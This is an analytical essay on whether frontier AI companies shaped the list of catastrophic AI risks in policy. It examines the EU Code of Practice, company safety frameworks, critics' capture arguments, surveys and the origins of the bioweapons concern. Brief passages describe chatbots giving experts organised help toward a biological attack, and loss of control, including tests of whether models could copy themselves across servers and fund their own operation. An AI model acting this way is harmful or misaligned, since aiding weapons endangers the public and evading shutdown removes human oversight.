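# Did AI companies shape the list of catastrophic AI risks?

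## The catastrophic risk list and the claim that companies shaped it

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, codes and company policies for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build. Since 2023, most of these texts have concentrated on the same few dangers. A model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help someone attack computer systems on a large scale (cyber offence), or act against human intentions in a way that nobody can correct or stop (loss of control). Some texts add harmful manipulation. These categories form the catastrophic risk list. Critics of the industry, many of them scholars of AI ethics, claim that the leading companies steered policymakers towards these dangers, which make their models look powerful, and away from harms caused by how the companies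 build and sell their products.

Which risks count as catastrophic depends partly on the threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower one: more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A threshold that counts money and institutions includes risks such as inequality, which a threshold based only on deaths would mostly exclude.

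### What is on the list

The most explicit official version of the list is in the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four "specified" risks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre uses the same four.

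The CBRN category covers any significant lowering of the barriers that keep malicious people from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times report that ran in The Star, gives an example. Experts whom AI companies had enlisted to vet their products shared more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots, some of them publicly available, gave organised help towards a biological attack.

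In the Code, cyber offence means large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. For example, a model might find an unknown flaw in a power grid's control software and write a program to exploit it. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Several companies test whether a model could copy itself across servers and earn the money to keep itself running. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, for instance in an election.

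Company policies look much the same. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists the risks covered in twelve companies' safety frameworks. These published policies state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Eight cover loss of control or a closely related capability, such as automating AI research. Only two cover manipulation, and only two (Cohere's and NVIDIA's) cover unlawful discrimination.

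Lists drawn up for other purposes vary more. Chin notes that a Chinese classification separates risks inherent in models, data and systems from risks in their application, including "cognitive" and ethical risks. Chin concludes that the way the literature selects and groups catastrophic risks seems fairly subjective. Chin's own list of six risks shows how a company list can spread without lobbying. Chin included CBRN, cyber offence and sudden loss of control because frontier companies typically test for them, then added gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

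### What the list leaves out

Deployment harms come from how companies build, sell and use AI products, and include discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy and poor working conditions for data labelers. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote an expert on one such case, in which Facebook advertisers could target housing ads by race while regulators failed to apply existing rules. Official texts still mention harms of this kind. The Code includes non-discrimination, privacy and the environment among the examples that signatories draw on when they compile their own list of further risks. A signatory must consider these examples but can conclude that none is a systemic risk of its model, whereas it must fully assess the four specified risks every time.

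The reasons some risks are on the list can be independent of the reasons others are missing, though the list's critics and defenders often treat the two as one question. Biological weapons might be on the list because biologists were worried about them, while discrimination might be missing because companies objected to including it. Companies might instead have influenced which risks were included but not which were left out.

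The AI Act's definition of systemic risk could also explain the omission without any company influence. The Act defines a systemic risk as one *specific* to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an advertising system that discriminates by race does not need those capabilities. An official could have removed discrimination from the list on that ground alone. But this explanation is incomplete. The Code also lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risk, so the definition leaves drafters room to decide either way.

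Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the other. An old paper on AI and pathogens helps explain why a risk was included, but not why others were left out. A company's lobbying against a discrimination rule does not show where the weapons category came from. The critics' full argument needs answers to both questions, and it also needs to show that attention to catastrophic risks reduces attention to deployment harms. That link is plausible, since legislators have limited time, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

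### Three versions of the claim

"Companies shaped the list" can mean that companies invented the categories. That claim is false for a category if even one person outside the companies and not paid by them wrote about it before the companies raised it with governments. This test applies to AI and biological weapons, AI and cyberattacks, and uncontrollable AI.

The claim can also mean that companies selected and promoted categories that other people had already described. Older texts don't count against this version, because it assumes that companies chose from a longer list. Such a list does exist. Saeri and colleagues report that an earlier review of 74 frameworks collected 1,725 documented risks and sorted most of them into 24 groups. If companies did the selecting, the risks they talk about should appear in policy while others of similar importance are left out. There should also be evidence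 of the process, such as company papers that share wording with later official ones, company funding for the research that officials cite, or a category that disappears at a stage when companies had access to the drafters.

Alternatively, the list may benefit companies even though they did nothing to shape it. Security officials worry about weapons because that is their job, and a rule about pathogens happens not to restrict the sale of hiring software. In that case, there would be no traces of company influence, and people with no ties to the industry would arrive at much the same list independently.

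In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a strong version of the accusation that companies shaped the list, based on dates. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, notes that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never mention societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of an open letter about existential risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had backed that May. Seconds later, she praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States.

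The sequence is real evidence that the letter influenced what a senior politician said. It does not show that companies invented the concern, because a topic's absence from some government papers shows only when governments took it up, not who thought of it. The comparison also covers societal collapse but not weapons or cyberattacks individually. Much else changed between 2021 and 2023, above all the release of ChatGPT, which would have altered official worries even if no executive had signed anything. Kayser-Bril settles on the selection version. He writes that a secret plan is less likely than that executives saw the power of the story and pushed ahead.

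He adds that other industries, from tobacco to nuclear power, played down the dangers of their products, and takes the AI companies' opposite behaviour as a sign of strategy. But the contrast could also suggest sincerity, since companies that talk up their own dangers when this is normally bad for business may do so because they believe in them. Almost all of the AI leaders asked about their greatest fear in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) named a pathogen that spreads too fast to contain. Sincere alarm and commercial advantage would both produce that answer, so motives are a poor way to tell the versions apart.

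### When influence amounts to capture

Critics often call the outcome regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarises the classic account by the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. The paper also gives reasons to expect trouble with AI in particular: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

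Wei and colleagues use a wider definition, which requires that a policy outcome go against the public interest and that industry brought it about by influencing policymakers through some identifiable mechanism. Stigler's followers mostly had in mind large firms that want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. The wider definition also covers rules that are too weak, or no rules at all, if industry obtained them.

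Influence alone is not capture, because companies may push policymakers towards a good policy. They also hold technical knowledge that regulators need, and Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable. A bad policy that officials reached without industry influence is a policy failure rather than capture, no matter how much companies profit from it.

Of the fifteen mechanisms that Wei and colleagues describe, agenda-setting is closest to the critics' claim. It means influencing which problems policymakers discuss, and how they frame them, before anyone drafts a rule. For example, a company sets the agenda when it tells officials that one goal of regulation matters more than the others and they adopt that ranking.

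Under this definition, a risk list that merely suits companies is not a case of capture, whatever damage it does. If companies invented or promoted the categories, that meets only the influence condition, and critics must still show that the public is worse off. The public could be worse off because a listed danger is imaginary and wastes effort, or because a missing harm goes unregulated. Whether a missing harm goes unregulated depends on the rest of the law. The EU AI Act has separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, so a harm absent from the Code's compulsory list may still fall under other articles. In a country without such duties, the same omission does more harm.

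Some disagreement will remain however much evidence there is, because people don't agree on what "the public interest" means here. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named fourteen different goals for AI regulation. Two people could agree on every fact about who wrote a list and still disagree about whether it is captured, because one ranks pandemics first and the other ranks civil rights first.

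### Four checks

Direct proof that companies shaped a list is rare, because most lobbying takes place in private and, as Wei and colleagues point out, political influence is hard to measure even when lobbying is public. Four checks on the public record can still narrow down which version of the claim fits a particular list.

The check on dates compares the earliest independent writing about AI and a given risk with the first company effort to put that risk before policymakers. It can disprove the claim that companies invented a risk, but it is much less able to disprove the claim that they selected which risks made the list. Publication order can also mislead. METR, an outside body, first proposed company safety frameworks, but the dates of later documents make it look as if influence ran from industry to government. The first company published a framework in September 2023, sixteen companies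 promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the EU's list followed in July 2025.

It also matters who drafted the text, who employed them, and who paid for the research behind it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that industry can support people who already hold convenient views instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Such funding is evidence that a company promoted those views, but it is little evidence of whether they are mistaken. People paid by a company may also publicly criticize it. The experts in the New York Times story had vetted products for AI companies, and one of them told the newspaper that the guardrails a company added after his testing were insufficient.

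The policies companies asked for and resisted are the most direct evidence of their motives. If companies wanted the list as a diversion, we would expect them to have welcomed rules on the listed risks and fought rules on deployment harms. If they fought both, the diversion theory is much weaker, though a company might still prefer to talk about catastrophe as long as no binding rules follow. It therefore matters whether a company supported a law or only a voluntary pledge. Public statements are a poor guide because, as Wei and colleagues note, many firms that back regulation in public are less supportive in private.

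The remaining check is to compare the list with ones on which companies had little say, and two surveys published in 2026 allow a first attempt. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous reasons and can revise their ratings. A bank paid for it, and the core research team declared no competing interests, though some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over five years. Assuming nobody takes additional measures, they put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, the two highest figures among the five risks they rated most severe. Power centralisation followed at 18.0%. With pragmatic countermeasures, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, the same as for environmental harm. Inequality and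 unemployment were at 11%, and AI misalignment, the nearest match to loss of control, fell to 9%.

The weapons and cyber items thus rank high even when companies don't draft the list. This counts against the claim that companies invented these risks, and is what one would expect if the list merely suits them. The omission of power centralisation and environmental harm is harder to explain by severity alone, at least at this study's low threshold. The figures are uncertain, though, because only experts who work on a risk scored it, and the mean severity of the top five risks differed by just 0.05 on a five-point scale.

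O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed a much larger group of 4,260 researchers, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations. Asked for the one thing that most worried them, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control. Malicious use drew 10.6%, misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, bias 4.5% and privacy 4.0%. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks. That is a fair point against the prominence of loss of control, but a weaker one against that of weapons and cyberattacks, which "malicious use" may well include. When the researchers instead ticked harms on a ready-made list, cybercrime was among their top three. The question was also about worry in general, and someone who worries most about jobs can still think that a law on catastrophes should cover pathogens.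 The answers date from mid-2024, when models were far weaker.

Neither survey is free of indirect company influence. By 2024 and 2025 the respondents had been hearing about the companies' preferred risks for a year or more, and if agenda-setting works as the critics describe, it would have influenced experts too. Lists from before 2023 are therefore better evidence on this point than any survey taken since. *Brainrot (2026)*, a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected AI risks, ties current safety priorities to corporate-led initiatives and technical research, but notes that think tanks, NGOs and academics also press their own interests on policymakers.

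## What the critics argue and how far the argument holds

The ethics critique took its present form in late March 2023. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. On 31 March Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The four had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.

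They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they objected that it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the existing harms. The harms they named were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that describing software as a mind leads people to trust chatbots uncritically and obscures the responsibility of builders, who should answer for what their products do. They called for laws that force companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

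The statement is an awkward starting point for the claim that companies shaped the list of catastrophic risks, because it criticised a non-profit institute whose letter asked companies to interrupt their most valuable work. The statement also does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. The connection to industry is mainly financial. Reuters reported that same week, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. By then she worked for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and so has its own interest in how governments treat them.

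### Later versions of the critique

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker extended the complaint to the weapons category. They argue that a fixation on CBRN weapons has kept policymakers from discussing existing military uses of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the industry, and Whittaker runs the messaging service Signal.

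Khlaaf and colleagues argue that worry about CBRN led governments to regulate by computing power and to consider limits on releasing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Almost no model passed that threshold when the paper was written, so an army could use an existing model for targeting without triggering any report. Commercial models also learn from large amounts of personal data, some of which attackers can extract by querying them, and a targeting system uses personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore recommend removing personal data from training sets and perhaps separating military AI from commercial models.

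Their evidence is uneven. The Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to help select targets in Gaza, with a heavy civilian death toll. But as the paper acknowledges, none of them is a foundation model, the general-purpose kind that frontier policy is about. For commercial models, the paper relies largely on proposals and sales pitches, such as Microsoft's suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. The paper also calls the CBRN risk hypothetical, which is harder to defend since experts shared their chatbot conversations with the New York Times. The AI Now Institute's *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024) makes the more careful claim that CBRN concerns "are not most pressing".

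*Mind the Gap* still weakens the defence that policymakers simply chose the uses of AI most likely to kill people. Military targeting would be a strong candidate on that basis, yet it is missing from the list. Company influence is only one possible explanation. Khlaaf and colleagues leave open whether someone excluded military uses to weaken regulation or whether nobody thought of them. Governments also buy military AI systems, which gives them their own reason to exempt those systems from civilian safety rules.

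Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for the origin of the alarm. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their argument that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, grew out of overlapping belief systems with roots in eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for instance, want to enhance human beings with technology, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. Believers expect a technology powerful enough to bring about paradise, so they must also expect that it could destroy humanity, and many respond by trying to build it first.

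Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label may not tell us anything. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) report a related objection, that the acronym lumps together distinct ideas. They add that even critics of the bundle admit they don't know how many AI developers hold these beliefs. A risk can also be real even if the concern about it has bad intellectual origins. And the argument about origins applies mostly to loss of control, since a police force can worry about hackers without having any view on the far future.

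This account describes sincere belief. If founders absorbed these ideas before they had companies, the companies did not need to invent a story for regulators. Kayser-Bril describes tactics instead. He argues that the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened the companies' profits, and that talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small and implied that only the makers could control the systems. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. But they had called for a joint halt, and a company that fears losing a race has reason not to stop alone, even if its executives were sincere.

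Kayser-Bril's better evidence concerns a double standard about proof. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Google, which owns YouTube, fits his theory fairly well, because Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI unit, called in 2023 for an international body on AI risks like the one on climate change. Meta fits badly, because Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculation about future AI. He said that current problems deserved full attention, which is close to the ethics critics' view.

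*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), the most recent of these texts, is about whose harm policymakers treat as a catastrophe. Silva and her co-author, Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, build on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought takes the white, bourgeois man to stand for all human beings. They argue that the scope of AI safety similarly determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They cite counts showing that safety papers hardly mention race, as well as two interviews from 2023. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

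Neither man was speaking for a company, and Hinton had recently left Google so that he could criticise it. Their ranking rests on the assumption that a harm to everyone outweighs any harm to some, and a person can believe that without being paid to. Silva disputes that assumption, so this is a disagreement about values, which evidence about lobbying could not resolve.

Between them, the critics rely on four premises about how talk of catastrophe serves the AI industry: it advertises the product, shifts blame to outsiders, draws attention away from present harms, and benefits established companies. Each premise can be true or false regardless of the others.

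### Danger as advertising

A company that warns about its product's dangers also tells investors and customers how capable the product is. Bristow and colleagues, who want the ethics and safety camps to cooperate, collected critics' claims that such warnings make the technology look sophisticated, attract recruits who want to work on something important, and bring in money. News organisations also gain, because dramatic stories attract readers. Academics who warn in good faith can therefore help companies without meaning to.

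Investment in generative AI did rise steeply. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, cite a figure of $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. But they found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that the rapid investment then made people more worried. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a party to the dispute, so the paper is partly a defence of its own side. Even so, the critics' evidence has a gap, because nobody has yet separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT, which millions of people were already using.

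Some dangers advertise a product better than others. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to anyone who defends a network, so a warning about cyber offence also describes something customers might buy. No company can openly sell help making a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control would be a defect, since customers want a model that obeys. Investors might see all three as signs of power. Still, if companies had chosen their risks for sales value, we would expect far more of them to cover cyber offence than biological and chemical weapons. In METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks, the same number of companies covered each.

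### Who gets the blame

The weapons and cyber categories both require a wrongdoer outside the company, and in loss of control the model itself causes the harm. The list mostly leaves out cases where a customer uses the product as the company intended and somebody else suffers. Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, gives the example in *AI Safety* (2024) of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons tied to race or gender. No hacker interfered, and the software may have worked as specified. The applicant may never learn the reason, because safety rules do not require the system to give one. Deepak P. fears that such a system could still pass as "safe AI".

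Gebru makes the same complaint about loss of control. She told TIME that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this is part of an effort to hide what is going on, by which she meant the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many in the Global South. Military targeting, the omission that Khlaaf and colleagues describe, also fits the pattern, since an army that buys a model is an authorised customer. Harmful manipulation, which only some lists include, is a partial exception because the manipulator could be a paying client such as a political campaign.

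The critics are thus largely right about what the list describes, but that does not mean companies escape responsibility for what is on it. A developer that signs the EU's Code must assess whether strangers could use its model to make a weapon, and act if they could. Few manufacturers accept a comparable duty to prevent other people's crimes. If companies wanted the misuse framing only to shift blame, it has worked poorly in Europe. It has shifted blame more successfully for harms with no outside wrongdoer, because a duty to stop terrorists does not help an applicant rejected by an AI system.

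### Whether future harms crowd out present ones

Critics usually call this the distraction argument. Deepak P. offers one piece of textual evidence for it. In the first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, "safety" mostly meant the safety of natural persons, alongside their health and fundamental rights. In December 2023, a month after the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the European Parliament issued a press release announcing a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe". He reads the change as a move from protecting people to certifying software. But the same sentence also includes a promise that AI would respect fundamental rights and democracy, and the press release is not the text of the law. This evidence is too thin to show that any concern was displaced.

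Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as a chain. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, help companies turn public discussion towards the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future AI. Those effects are then supposed to distract from present harms. They question each link:

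- On executives, they reply that business leaders have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually while playing risks down. Existing wealth and power explain this better than doomsday talk does.
- On company framing, they point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers, for their part, complained in 2024 that restrictive agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which is odd behaviour for a company that wants to publicise danger.
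- On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The company examples prove little. A firm can apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss extinction with ministers, and it can silence employees while its chief executive gives interviews about AI risk. The examples from legislation are stronger because they show that politicians can work on both kinds of harm in the same year, but they don't show how much more politicians would have done about discrimination if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. The paper also takes existential risk to mean mainly human extinction, so its conclusion does not necessarily apply to attention to cyberattacks or smaller weapons incidents. Swoboda and colleagues concede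 that there may be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the premise on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, dealt with its immediate effects on society, or dealt with its benefits. People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which respondents considered much more concerning than existential ones.

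A sample that large would probably have revealed a strong distraction effect from headlines. The experiments are therefore evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which frightened voters stop caring about discrimination. Politicians who drop the subject can hardly claim that catastrophe stories made the public lose interest in it.

What policymakers did is a separate matter, because people can worry about several risks at once but legislative time is limited. An official might care about discrimination as much as ever and still move it to an optional annex. Officials also encountered the subject over months, in meetings with executives and at summits that companies attended, whereas the survey participants saw a few headlines. If crowding out happened, there should be evidence of it in meeting agendas, budgets and successive drafts of official texts.

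### The charge from open-source and free-market critics

People who agree with the ethics critics on little else also support the last premise, that established companies gain. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team and now backs AI start-ups, said that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture the regulation of their own industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar accusation against Anthropic alone, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. By 2026 "fear-based marketing" had become a catchphrase in the dispute.

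These critics have interests too. Ng's start-ups build on other people's models, LeCun's employer released its model weights openly, and Sacks came to government from venture capital. These interests don't justify dismissing the critics, but they do mean that their word is not independent evidence.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, bases the charge on the economist Bruce Yandle's model of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because closed shops meant more customers. On this view, AI safety advocates are the sincere Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. Rules impose costs that only big companies can absorb, so those companies gain market share even though they must comply too. R Street sees competition as the motive. It observes that leadership in AI has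 alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

R Street shows that regulatory capture would be rational for large developers, but it doesn't identify a rule that they obtained this way. The best-known rule of 2023 fits the theory poorly. The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order applied only to models larger than almost any that then existed, so it burdened the richest developers and spared start-ups. Limits on releasing model weights fit much better, because they would burden open developers and every small firm that builds on open models, while companies that sell access to closed models would lose nothing. Ng's accusation is therefore more plausible for rules about open weights than for reporting duties based on size.

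The ethics critics argue that companies gain from rules that are too narrow or too late, whereas R Street and Sacks think they gain from rules that are too heavy and too early. In the arguments that Bristow and colleagues collected, companies appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules on "lesser" technologies that pose no existential threat, and so escape questions about copyright, surveillance and pay. Both views could be right about different rules, since a company might want a licence requirement for its rivals and no discrimination law for itself. But one weak, voluntary text cannot be evidence for both, because a pledge that binds nobody does not shut out competitors.

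The two groups do agree on the mechanism. They think that alarm gives executives a privileged place in the discussion, as the people who understand the danger, and that well-meaning advocates help them get it. Neither argument requires a conspiracy. R Street thinks many safety advocates are undoubtedly sincere, and Bristow and colleagues think academics can promote corporate interests by accident. Because both groups argue mostly from who would benefit, they leave open whether the list was selected to benefit companies or merely suits them.

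The critics propose very different remedies. DAIR wants regulation that protects the people AI affects, and wants them to have a say in it. R Street prefers private governance through industry bodies, insurers and competing providers of rules. It also treats fear of unemployment as one of the "technopanics" that lead to bad laws. Free-market critics would not want discrimination and labour rights to replace catastrophic risks in frontier policy.

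### The arguments companies make in the news

If danger were the industry's main argument, it should appear often when companies try to influence regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) provide a rough count in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, such as lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found narratives that served to justify the company's or government's behaviour, which they sorted into 11 recurring types.

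The most common narrative, in 16% of all articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%. Next came appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, and then competitiveness, at 12%. Less often, companies complained of inconsistent rules, said that lawmakers misunderstand the technology, or asked governments to let innovation come first. The narrative types do not include the claim that AI is too dangerous to leave to anyone else. Birhane and colleagues are severe critics of the industry and call its influence an emergency, so they had little reason to overlook such a narrative if it had been common.

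This somewhat weakens the claim that fear is the industry's most successful strategy. In these articles, companies mostly argued, as other industries do, that rules are costly and that other countries will win. The same arguments also work against rules on catastrophic risk, which impose paperwork too. A company could use alarm to steer the debate toward catastrophic risks and then complain about red tape once a rule is drafted, but critics usually describe a simpler strategy.

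The figures should be read with caution. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum because those articles dealt with capture, and the other 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search. The narratives were rarer in the Reuters set, where 13% of articles mentioned stifled innovation and 11% red tape, compared with 24% and 28% in the forum set. One news agency's coverage cannot represent everything companies tell officials, especially in private. Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

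Deciding what counted as capture was also hard. Two team members read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed every disagreement, and the published totals include only the labels they agreed on. Some disputes were about fine distinctions, such as whether a company had ignored a privacy law or misread it to its own advantage. But a different pair of readers could have produced a noticeably different count, and the two leading narratives are only one article apart.

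The categories and dates matter more to the question of whether companies shaped the risk list. The 27 mechanisms include hyping a technology and playing down its harms, but not exaggerating its dangers, and agenda-setting has no entry of its own. Readers recorded narratives in their own words, so they could have noted alarm, but the scheme did not prompt them to look for it. The Reuters articles come from three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The earliest period begins in October 2023, after the open letters of March and May 2023 and the months in which Kayser-Bril says executives changed the subject.

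## How biological and chemical weapons came onto the list

The category of weapons of mass destruction existed long before anyone connected it with AI. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined it as atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable effect. Most states later banned biological and chemical weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

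Congress wrote nearly the same grouping into American criminal law in 1994. A year later the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and Congress responded with a programme to prepare American cities for such attacks. At the end of the decade Congress also made it a crime, in narrow circumstances, to share instructions for making bombs or weapons of mass destruction. Semafor, a news site, judged in a 2023 article on AI and bioterrorism that this law had not been very effective. Legislators in the 1990s worried that the early internet could give dangerous knowledge to people without training, much as officials now worry about chatbots.

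Officials had treaties, inspectors and budgets for biological and chemical weapons before they had a policy on AI. That history does not explain why the weapons are on the list, because discrimination also had old laws and agencies to enforce them. Congress banned it in employment in 1964 and in housing in 1968. Critics ask why frontier AI policy made it compulsory to address the weapons but optional to address discrimination.

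### Warnings before ChatGPT

An early official warning came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and funded. Its final report, in March 2021, listed the use of AI to engineer more lethal pathogens among the threats to the United States. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Pathogens took up little space in a long report that was mostly about competition with China, so the report is weak evidence that companies promoted the risk. But because of the commission's industry ties, it is not independent evidence that companies didn't invent the risk.

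The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, hosts a conference every two years on how new science might affect the weapons treaties. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to talk about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company's scientists later said they had never considered this. To prepare the talk, they set their software to look for poisons instead of medicines, and within hours it had proposed thousands of molecules, including known chemical weapons. They did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could make them.

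Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022, with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health had paid for the software. In *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, his slides for a 2024 seminar at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Ekins said the company had received more than 20 grants since 2016, worth about $21.2 million in total.

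In this case the idea passed from a government laboratory to a company. The company used AI, but it made no chatbots and had little to gain from the alarm. Urbina and his colleagues feared that the press might turn from celebrating AI-designed drugs to condemning AI-designed toxins, and that investment would fall. Some of their proposed remedies would nevertheless suit the frontier companies. They recommended controlling access to such models and cited OpenAI's early waiting list for GPT-3 as an example to follow.

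National security specialists noticed the paper quickly. That August, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the law and national security publication Lawfare interviewed two of the paper's authors in a podcast, Patja, Sewell and colleagues' *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (2022). However, the paper was about chemicals and specialised software that an expert must operate, while frontier policy is mostly about general-purpose models that anyone can ask for help. Concern about such models reached Congress in 2023.

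### Matheny's testimony

Jason Matheny served on the national security commission and ran the US intelligence community's advanced research agency before becoming head of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that works largely for the American government. He described his career to the House intelligence committee on 28 February 2023 (*Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, 2023). According to RAND (2023), he presented synthetic biology and AI as two significant threats to national security.

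A week later, Matheny connected them in his 8 March testimony to a Senate committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). He listed new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons as grave applications of AI. He asked for more spending on biodefence because AI might help people design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. In April he told another Senate panel that new cyber and biological weapons without reliable defences were what kept him up at night (Matheny, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

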